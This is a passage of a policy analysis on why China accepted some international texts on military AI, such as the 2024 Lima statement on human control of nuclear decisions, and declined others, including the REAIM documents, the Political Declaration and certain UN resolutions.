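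Some passages in the Blueprint probably suited China. Under the sixth point, controls on dangerous military AI should not undermine fair access to the technology for other purposes. The twelfth says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and the fourteenth recognises that states have different security concerns. These passages were evidently meant to accommodate governments outside the Western alliances, and Pakistan was among those that endorsed the Blueprint.

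### Who endorsed in Seoul and who did not

Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The number that attended is less clear. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada counts 96 countries present and 30 that did not endorse, but 61 and 30 add up to only 91. CISS (2024), a research centre at Tsinghua University that sent Chinese experts to Seoul, counts 96 "countries and regions". The South Korean ministry says that over 90 states took part in the ministerial roundtable, so the figure of 30 may refer to governments represented at the roundtable.

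Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists four states with nuclear weapons among the endorsers: the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. Pakistan had not been part of the three-power nuclear commitment, so the wording was acceptable to at least one nuclear power outside that group. Russia was not invited, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to attend and not endorse. India and Israel, which are outside the treaty, did not endorse either.

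### The A Coruña text

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. REAIM (2026) presents its outcome document, the 28-paragraph *Pathways to Action*, as a way of putting the earlier principles into practice. The document's central idea is "responsible by design", meaning that governments should consider legal and safety requirements from the first planning stages until they retire a system. Systems that support decisions should not replace human judgement, and the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the situation, the function, and factors such as the operator's training and fatigue.

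Most of the recommendations are for national governments. These include involving military personnel in development and testing, assessing risks before using a system, conducting legal reviews of weapons, and protecting data from tampering. Governments are also advised to keep audit trails, set out clear chains of command, and consider appointing an official responsible for military AI. Several of these measures resemble those in the Political Declaration, although the audit trails and the appointed official are more specific than anything in the Declaration.

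The international recommendations are voluntary. They include sharing information on national policies, holding joint exercises, exploring visits to facilities, and considering crisis-communication arrangements. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, which is similar to the last recommendation, but they did not endorse the A Coruña text.

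The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it builds on the Seoul Blueprint. Paragraph 7 calls for steps to put the Blueprint's principles into operation, and paragraph 26 calls on states to raise awareness of them in their own industries. A government that had objected to the Blueprint's nuclear clause would therefore not have escaped it entirely. China's absence from the list of endorsers does not prove that it had no objection to the clause, but it does show that leaving the clause out was not enough to win China's endorsement.

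By the end of the summit, 35 of the 85 states present had endorsed the text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) described this as around a third, though it is closer to two-fifths. The Spanish foreign ministry's online list of endorsers has since grown to 45. About two-thirds are European, and the only African states are Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal.

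Several delegates blamed the low number on tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar argument and add that the American and Chinese delegations were both substantially smaller than in Seoul. These explanations fit countries that worry about offending Washington better than they fit China, which had also declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint when the United States supported it.

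The four texts compare as follows.

| Text | Nuclear clause | What endorsers undertake | Endorsers | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | None | To work to keep humans accountable and continue a dialogue | About 60 | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | None in the final version | To apply ten measures, publish information and promote the text | 54 by March 2024 | Did not endorse |
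| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | In the fifth of twenty points | To continue discussions and help build expertise | 61 | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | None | No list of firm undertakings; recommendations to states and others | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse |

### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials described their own principles at both summits, but in the published accounts they did not explain why China withheld its endorsement. Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to Seoul. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), he said all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent and responsible in using military AI, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also called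 for better risk assessment and training, and for controls graded by risk.

The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, then listed five Chinese principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance, and multilateralism. She said other parties had recognised them well and that China would remain "open and constructive". The Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" China's decision, but did not explain the decision either.

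Nine weeks later in Lima, the two presidents called for military AI to be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner", almost exactly what Ma had asked of the major powers in Seoul.

China set out the same five principles more fully in its UN submission, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which responded to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Under the people-centred principle, humans always bear final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems. The submission also supports international humanitarian law, personnel training and measures to limit proliferation, provided they do not hinder innovation. The Seoul Blueprint has a counterpart to each of these points.

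China's position differs most clearly from the Blueprint in what it asks of powerful states. Under China's first principle, countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" or to harm the legitimate security interests of others. The Blueprint mentions the risk of an arms race but does not call on states to stop pursuing superiority. This could be a real objection, since China may see little point in rules of conduct that leave an American lead in place. But China endorsed the Call to Action, which had no such passage either.

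Li Chijiang, who led the delegation to A Coruña, came from the same arms control department. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the department's account of his speech, in which he described China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". He said that weapon systems should always remain under human control, that countries should abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage", and that the UN should play its due role in setting rules by broad consensus. He also said China would continue bringing AI into its armed forces without entering an arms race, and would keep its policy transparent.

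Li's position on human control is broader than the Lima statement because it covers weapon systems in general. This makes it unlikely that China declined to endorse the A Coruña text because it rejects human control in principle. Li's remarks about the UN and broad consensus may reflect an objection to how REAIM reaches its texts, but he did not give this as China's reason for withholding support.

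### Reasons that others have offered

Analysts told Wang in November 2023 that China had not endorsed the Political Declaration because it was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

Just Security says China did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint mainly because it objected to the language on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The article gives no source for this, and the Chinese statements from the summit do not mention nuclear weapons. The claim does fit American reports that China spent much of 2024 resisting a commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. It is also compatible with the commitment China accepted in Lima, which does not cover the actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision. But the objection cannot fully explain China's conduct, because China also stayed out of the Political Declaration,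 from which the United States had removed the nuclear clause.

The fullest list of reasons comes from Jin Liang, a writer for the Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. Jin was writing about A Coruña, and Geopolitechs presents the piece separately from Li's official remarks. According to Jin, China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and saw no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early. China also feared that the framework could entrench Western dominance. Because China is catching up quickly, it wanted to keep room to develop and deploy these systems.

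The complaint about vagueness has some independent support. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, wrote after the Seoul summit that governments disagreed about what "responsible AI" meant and that this was an obstacle to shared rules. The complaint about early movers is partly fair. The A Coruña text recognises "existing asymmetries" between states and recommends technology cooperation and help for developing countries, but it does not propose any way of making leading militaries give up part of their advantage.

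However, Jin says both that the text lacks practical force and has limited value, and that it might restrict China's technological independence. These claims are in tension, though they could both be true if Chinese officials expect loose principles to become firm rules over time. Jin does not make that argument. The Call to Action was at least as vague and did no more to address early movers, yet China endorsed it in 2023.

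Jin also thinks China and the United States had some reasons in common. Neither can easily check what the other's military does with AI, so each fears keeping its word while the other cheats. Jin calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each has an incentive not to. Both countries accepted the Lima statement even though it was just as hard to verify.

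## Whether a narrower promise is easier to accept

The Lima statement asked less of China than the Seoul Blueprint did, and that could be the whole reason China accepted one and stayed out of the other. But "less" can mean several things. A text is narrow if it covers little and asks little, which depends on:

- its subject, which may be only the use of nuclear weapons or everything that armed forces do with AI;
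- the functions it reaches, which may be only the final decision or also the warnings and advice that inform it and the orders that carry it out;
- the duties it creates, which may amount to affirming a principle or may be a list of measures to apply.

A text can be narrow or broad in its subject, in the functions it covers, and in what its supporters promise. The nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint has a narrow subject but covers every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use. The Call to Action covers all military AI, but its supporters promise little more than accountability and further talks. The Political Declaration is broad in all three respects, and the Lima statement is narrow in all three.

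| Text | Subject | Functions | Duties | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | All military AI | Decisions made with AI, in general | Work towards accountability, keep talking | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | All military AI | Development, testing, deployment and use | Ten measures and six undertakings | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint, nuclear clause, 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Informing and executing the decision | Stress that human control is crucial | Did not endorse the Blueprint |
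| Lima statement, 2024 | Nuclear weapons | The decision to use them | Affirm the need for human control | Affirmed |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear weapons | Command systems as a whole | Publish policies on human control | Abstained |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | All military AI | From first planning to retirement | Voluntary recommendations | Did not endorse |

China accepted one text on all military AI and one on nuclear weapons, and it held back from texts of both kinds, so subject does not explain its choices. Length does not explain them either, since the Call to Action, which China accepted, has more points than the Blueprint, which it did not. Light duties are a slightly better explanation, because both texts that China accepted commit states to almost nothing. But the Blueprint commits them to hardly more, and the A Coruña recommendations are voluntary, so light duties were evidently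 not enough to secure China's support.

Among the nuclear texts, China's choices line up best with which functions each text covers. China accepted the text about the final decision and held back from the two that extend to the systems around it. Three texts are a small sample, and governments agreed to them at different times and places. Still, one would expect this pattern from a government that is willing to promise that a human will decide, but not to promise anything about its warning and command systems.

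The history of the negotiation also suggests that a narrower promise was easier to accept. If the press reports that Lawfare cited were right, Washington went into the Woodside summit wanting to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control. That request had narrowed by the time of the Lima meeting, so China did not simply accept what Washington first wanted. Neither government has published its drafts, so it is hard to say how much the request narrowed.

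### Why a small promise might appeal to a rival

The argument that rivals are more likely to accept narrow texts has two premises. The first is that governments will accept a limit on something they do not want to do. The second is that a single clear rule, such as a ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, leaves their other programmes unrestricted. If both are true, a rival gives up nothing by accepting a narrow text, so it has little reason to refuse.

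The premise about unwanted actions is plausible for nuclear launch. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon on its own, a scenario governments have found relatively easy to disavow. Sullivan made the same point when he called the Lima statement low-hanging fruit.

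But if the promise required no concession from China, China could have made it at Woodside. Lawfare suggests one reason it did not. The United States had already committed itself to human control over nuclear decisions, so it would have conceded nothing by repeating the commitment jointly with China. That might have made the deal less attractive to Beijing. Even when a promise requires no concession, a government may withhold it until it gets something in return.

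A government may also hesitate to make a promise it has no plan to break. Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one obstacle to such agreements. A military that does not want automated launch today may be unsure what it will want in fifteen years, when warning times could be shorter and its adversaries' systems faster. The institute thinks people often exaggerate both this obstacle and the speed of technical change, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. On that view, an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years.

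The premise that a narrower promise is easier to accept needs qualifying. Governments may accept a limit on something they do not want and do not expect to want, provided they gain something else from it.

The Lima statement does not prevent either country from expanding its other military uses of AI, which is further evidence that a bright line leaves other programmes free. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Trump and Xi had discussed AI at the White House six days earlier. Chinese State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote the same month that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic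 Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries.

The broad texts impose such light duties that they leave military AI programmes about as free as a narrow promise does. The Call to Action, the Seoul Blueprint and the A Coruña text do not prohibit any class of weapon, and a state that applied the Political Declaration's ten measures could still build what it liked if it tested the systems and trained the operators. A narrow text does leave programmes free, but that gives a rival little reason to prefer it.

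A specific promise might be riskier for a government than a broad one because it is easier to tell when the government has broken it. Breaking a rule against automated launch would be obvious, whereas people could argue for years about whether a government had been "responsible". This applies less strongly to the Lima statement because the two governments had not agreed what human control means.

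### The nuclear clause that the United States deleted

The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, included a statement on nuclear weapons that the final version left out. In a speech at the UN on 13 November 2023, quoted by Lawfare, Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, said Washington had removed the statement to keep it from being a "stumbling block" for states considering whether to endorse. She said the statement was based on the three-power nuclear commitment and many governments had welcomed it, but consultations had shown that governments still had a lot to discuss about AI and nuclear weapons.

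The sentence on nuclear weapons had the narrowest subject of any item in the Declaration. The rest covered all military uses of AI, yet governments were apparently readier to accept those ten measures than the one sentence. A narrow promise can still be hard to accept if its subject is sensitive. Jenkins's explanation also suggests that the objection was to the nuclear subject itself, since she did not say that the wording reached too far into warning and command systems. She may have been summarising a range of objections, though, and some of them could have been about those systems.

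Jenkins did not name the states concerned. Lawfare says it is unclear which governments other than China objected to the provision, or why. A nuclear power might have worried about its command systems. A state without nuclear weapons might have disliked endorsing a text that treated nuclear use as a matter for "sovereign decisions". This is a guess, but the Seoul Blueprint gives it some support, because it paired almost the same words with a reassurance about nuclear disarmament, and 61 states endorsed it in September 2024, ten months after Jenkins spoke. Whatever the objection was in 2023, most of those governments could accept the wording by then.

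The United States kept the policy when it deleted the sentence. In early November 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks repeated the pledge from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Washington had only stopped asking other states to endorse that position along with the rest of the Declaration.

China also stayed out of the shortened Declaration, which no longer had the nuclear sentence. That deletion is a poor test of whether a narrower promise is easier to accept, because it removed the item with the narrowest subject and left all the measures and undertakings in place. Keeping the nuclear sentence and deleting everything else would have been a better test. The Lima statement came fairly close to that, though it also covered fewer functions than the original sentence. But the setting and the authors had changed too, so China's acceptance in Lima cannot be attributed to narrowness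 alone.

### The two accounts of the September 2026 talks

The next exchanges between the two presidents concerned AI as a whole. In the days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related incidents affecting national security.

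According to the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's talks on 24 September, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that humans must keep control of AI technology. He added that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, compare views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. Late the following evening, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

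Lonergan thinks the Chinese sentence from September echoes the Lima statement. The two are similar in spirit, but the September sentence is much broader because it covers all AI, civilian and military. It specifies no function and creates no duty. Xi said it to Trump, whereas both governments reported that both presidents had affirmed the Lima promise. Lonergan and Berkowitz each describe the American fact sheet, and neither mentions a sentence on human control in it.

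China raised this broad subject itself, so it probably doesn't object to broad subjects as such. It seems comfortable with very general language about human control when that language commits it to nothing specific, and it seems to have accepted the Call to Action on the same basis.

### Bessent's claim about Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent gave CNBC three versions of what they had agreed. Reuters quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

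These are different promises. A warship gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order makes a military decision by itself, so it would break a rule about "any military decisions", but it would not launch a major operation. If a general orders an offensive and leaves software to choose all the targets, a human has launched the operation, so the general would satisfy the last version but could easily violate the first. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because someone who only watches a screen is involved in a sense. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the two governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

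Trump's remarks that week were vaguer. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that both leaders thought it would be good to have some limits on AI, at least at a minimum. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At the White House on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", Frudd reports, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Sputnik, the Russian state agency, reported the White House remarks as saying that he had agreed with Xi to draw up AI safety rules together, in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). None of these remarks mentions military decisions. Trump may have left that part out, but it is odd that only the Treasury Secretary mentioned an agreement he called very important.

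Bessent was in a position to know, since he had worked on the incident channel before the September summit and sat beside Trump at the start of the Shenzhen talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. He also had a reason to play up the result, because he was presenting it as one of the trip's main achievements. The talks had produced no major breakthrough, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before they took place. Frudd's newspaper, the Epoch Times, asked the White House for more detail about the agreement but had received no answer when it published his story.

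### Whether Beijing has confirmed it

The official Chinese account does not support Bessent's version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王 (2026) reported for Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (English wording from Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The sentence does not refer to military decisions, and it comes at the end of a passage on Xi's own views, after trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Trump's part of the account includes AI only in a list of areas for cooperation, next to farm products and energy. The part on what both men agreed mentions an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but not AI.

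The same text contains a small sign that the United States can report more agreement than China does. The White House had said in September that both countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence". In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, Trump uses the Chinese equivalent of that term, but Xi still calls it artificial intelligence.

China's defence ministry held its monthly press conference on 26 November, a week after the meeting. According to the ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), a reporter mentioned Shenzhen and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The spokesman, Chen Xi, answered that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" of the two presidents, but he did not say what the consensus included. He did not mention AI in that answer or when another reporter asked about Trump's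 remarks in Shenzhen about Taiwan.

By the end of November, no Chinese official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied what Bessent said. The foreign ministry takes questions almost every day, so the foreign press could have missed a short reply. But Beijing had plenty of chances to publicise an agreement that would have flattered both presidents, and it apparently did not use them. After Lima, by contrast, the ministry published its second, fuller account within hours.

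If Bessent's claim is accurate, China accepted a limit that covers all major military actions, which is much broader than the Lima statement. That would count against the idea that China will agree only to promises about nuclear weapons. It would still fit the rest of the narrowness argument, because in Bessent's last version the promise applies only to the moment when someone launches an operation, and it creates no duties. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a major operation, and the promise would not restrict anything below that threshold. Bessent made the same point when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

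If Bessent overstated what Xi agreed to, then most likely Xi repeated his general line on human control and Bessent turned it into a military commitment. In that case, the Lima statement would remain the most specific promise on military AI that China has made jointly with the United States. Alternatively, Xi may have agreed to the military principle in conversation but preferred to keep it out of the written account so that other governments could not quote it back to him. Such a promise would also be narrow in that only the people in the room could hold him to it.

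### Narrow next steps that analysts propose

The most concrete proposals come from two participants in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times described the proposals shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by either country on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the strike.

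Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed red lines against AI that decides independently to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

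Jiang's red line on nuclear use would add little to the Lima statement except the word "AI". The rule on cyberattacks is narrow because it covers a small subject and applies only to the decision to begin an attack. But a military might want software that can strike an opponent's networks faster than a person could approve the attack. A rule against this would test whether rivals accept narrow limits even when they must give up something useful, which the Lima statement did not. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals, and the Straits Times reports that Washington remains wary of restraints that could slow its technological progress.

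Lonergan would leave limits aside for now. She points out that the September arrangements do not restrain innovation, change the balance of AI power or include any means of verification, and argues for judging them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and easier to reach in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. Even these depend on militaries sharing information they would rather keep secret.

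Liao wants governments to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

Perry World House has started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, and different political leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers, might accept in the short and longer term. The institute doubts that Cold War-style treaties can work among three nuclear peers. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. The institute sees more room for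 cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in most other parts of either field.

The institute's reasoning, however, supports an agreement on testing or training more than a bright line. It argues that AI's military effects depend less on what any one model can do than on how armed forces build it into their training, doctrine and routines. It also notes that many AI standards and testing practices are already partly public, because the technology is largely commercial, and that governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. An agreement on testing or training for nuclear-related AI would still be narrow in subject, but it would extend well beyond the launch decision to the systems that inform it, about which China has so far avoided making promises.

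## Whether the forum decides who will agree: leaders' summits, invited coalitions and the United Nations

China made its narrowest promise on military AI in a meeting with the US president, and it did not endorse broader texts that groups of states had put together. Either a preference for narrow promises or a preference for certain settings could explain this record. The UN votes of late 2025 come closest to a test of the two explanations, which would need cases where the setting changed while the text stayed roughly the same, or where the text changed and the setting did not.

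A forum is the setting in which governments agree on a text. Forums differ in who convenes them, who may take part, how participants adopt a text, and who is watching.

| Forum | Members | Convener | How a text passes | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meeting, such as Lima | Two presidents | The two governments | Both must accept it | Both publics, other nuclear powers |
| REAIM summit | States the hosts invite | A host government and its partners | Each state endorses the finished text or does not | Other participants, the press |
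| Political Declaration | Any state that endorses | The United States, until 2025 | Each state endorses the finished text or does not | Mainly the other endorsers |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Any member can propose a draft | A majority votes for it | Every government, through a public record |

How a text is adopted affects how much a reluctant government can demand. The Lima statement required Xi's consent, so China could hold out for wording it liked, and by Sullivan's account the negotiation took about a year. In Seoul, the hosts could publish their Blueprint with or without China. A government can press for changes during the drafting of such a text, but it must then either endorse the final version or decline. The General Assembly can also outvote China, but China can abstain there to register doubts without opposing the text.

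### Why the setting might matter to China

Status explains little of what China did. A government that sees itself as a great power might prefer a meeting of two leaders to the Seoul list, where China would have been one of 62 endorsers and no more prominent than the smallest. But Biden and Xi met as equals at Woodside in 2023 and made no nuclear promise, and earlier that year China endorsed the Call to Action alongside dozens of other states.

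A leaders' meeting also makes it easier to exchange a concession on one subject for a concession on another. The Lima meeting covered much besides AI, so the two sides could have done this there. In Seoul, the hosts could offer China friendlier wording but not, for example, a change in American export controls. However, a private bargain may leave no record. The Lima accounts mention the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI, but that support may have been part of a bargain or may simply have been listed as something that had gone well.

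Coalition texts also tend to lead to follow-up meetings, and whoever runs those meetings influences how the text develops. This is a good explanation for why China avoided the Political Declaration, whose follow-up Washington led, but a weaker one for why it did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint. China had already agreed in the Call to Action to continue the REAIM dialogue, and it kept sending delegations to summits that other governments ran.

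Chinese officials talk mostly about the UN, which they recommended in The Hague in 2023 and again in A Coruña in 2026. In *Statement at the General Debate* in October 2025, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department called the UN's role over the past eighty years "irreplaceable" (Sun, 2025). Later that month, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, another Chinese diplomat warned of "bloc confrontation" in cyberspace (Shen, 2025). Shen was not talking about REAIM, but a Chinese official could easily describe it that way, since its hosts left out Russia and most of the endorsers in A Coruña were European.

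A stated preference for the UN is weak evidence on its own, because a government that wants to delay an agreement also has a reason to send the subject to a body with 193 members. China's votes on texts that reach the UN are more informative.

### The founders of REAIM take their subject to New York

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, have sponsored General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. The first, resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. When they introduced another in autumn 2025, 63 states had joined as co-sponsors, according to United Nations transcripts. The resolutions have the same sponsors and subject as the Seoul summit, but the Assembly has a different membership, audience and procedure for adopting texts. If China's objection was to invited coalitions, it should have been more favorable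 to the Assembly resolutions.

China apparently voted for the 2025 resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as opponents, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstainers. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or was among the 16 members that cast no vote. It is unlikely to have skipped the vote, because it voted on other disarmament texts at the same meeting, opposing a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament and abstaining on another on autonomous weapons.

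China also raised no public objection in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member votes on drafts before they go to the full Assembly. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States asked for votes on the draft or on parts of it. China did not, and it is not listed among the seven states that explained their votes. This does not establish how China voted on the 2024 resolution, but China took part in the follow-up by sending the UN the submission that sets out its five principles.

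Nine weeks after the Assembly's vote, China declined to endorse the A Coruña text. This seems to strongly support the idea that the forum matters, because the subject was the same and Chinese policy had little time to change.

However, the texts also differed in content. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, writes that the resolution urges states to pursue efforts at every level to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It also arranges a three-day exchange of views in 2026, which UN staff would summarise for the Assembly that autumn. The A Coruña text goes into much more detail about what governments should do. A government willing to keep talking but wary of detailed advice would have supported the resolution and declined the A Coruña text even if both had come from the same forum. The Call to Action was also mostly about further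 discussion, and China endorsed it at an invited summit.

The United States had also changed its position, voting for the 2024 resolution but against its 2025 successor. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), an editorial in a newsletter that follows the First Committee, quotes the American delegation as saying that settling the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". China apparently voted for the 2025 text, and this could not have been mistaken for following Washington's lead, whereas endorsing the Blueprint in Seoul the previous year would have put China on the same list as the United States.

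The United States now also seems to prefer some forums over others. Since 2025 it has opposed UN texts on military AI and stayed out of the A Coruña text, but it has agreed to a channel with China for messages about AI incidents. The Trump administration openly objects to UN governance of AI, whereas Chinese officials praise the UN, so bilateral talks are the forum both governments are most likely to accept.

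### China's votes on other UN texts

China abstained on two of the other UN texts on military AI in 2025, so the UN setting alone was not enough to win its support.

| Resolution, autumn 2025 | For–against–abstaining | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems (80/23) | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against | Against |
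| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Experts on verifying nuclear disarmament (First Committee vote) | 167–2–2 | In favour | Against | Against |

The resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged the states that discuss these weapons in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible international instrument, with a view to negotiating one later. Unlike the Dutch and South Korean resolution, it was a step towards limits on a type of weapon. On the same day and in the same forum, China apparently supported a text that arranged more talks and abstained on two that could have led to constraints on its armed forces, so the forum cannot explain the difference.

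The fourth row shows that China has supported at least one UN text about nuclear weapons. Brazil and Norway proposed a group of scientific and technical experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament, and China voted for it, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Only Russia and the United States voted against. The proposal required very little of China for the time being, since the group would not meet until 2027 and its task was to study how verification could work.

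In the same roll call, members voted separately on several paragraphs, and China abstained on the fourth. India had called for a vote on that paragraph because it wanted the experts to work by consensus, which would have let any participant block a conclusion. China's abstention hints that it also prefers consensus, though it may have had another reason. Its delegate in A Coruña said the UN should set rules on military AI by "broad consensus", and consensus protects a reluctant state much better than a majority vote in the General Assembly does. When Chinese officials say they prefer the UN, they may mean a UN body that works by consensus.

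### Why the UN setting was not enough for resolution 80/23

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23 and submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly. None of the six has nuclear weapons. Introducing the draft on 30 October 2025, Mexico's delegate said consultations had begun in July and that the text would create no new mechanism and cost nothing. His remarks are in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript whose wording is not always reliable.

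The UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems. It also asked nuclear-weapon states for policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states should tell "relevant forums" how they are putting this into practice, though only voluntarily and without harming their national security. The Assembly also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

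The wording on not initiating decisions autonomously is close to what China accepted in Lima. China could also easily recognise its own position in Mexico's text, because the preamble cites the Lima statement alongside British and French policy on human control. Australia voted in favour and said it appreciated that the text supported existing commitments by China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. China abstained, and the other three voted against it.

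Countries are routinely outvoted at the UN, but China is often on the winning side. For example, it co-sponsored a resolution on preventing an arms race in space that passed by 177 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. On resolution 80/23, however, states without nuclear weapons voted to tell the nuclear powers how to run their command systems, and all nine nuclear-armed states abstained or voted against. Because every state has a voice at the UN, the forum suits China better when most states want to restrain the United States than when they want to restrain China.

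Reaching Critical Will records that China explained its vote in the First Committee. According to Mennesson and Harjani, its reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear-weapon states, but those states gave different reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The summary does not make clear which argument China shared. This matters here because the Western objection is to the content, while the Russian one is largely to the forum.

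Chinese comments on another draft suggest a further reason. The day before the committee voted, China's delegate criticised the Japanese resolution for trying to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard. He said that countries have nuclear forces of different sizes and face different threats, so they should decide for themselves what to disclose. An Assembly request to publish policies on nuclear command systems could meet the same objection, even though resolution 80/23 leaves room for national security. This comparison is an inference, because the delegate was not talking about AI.

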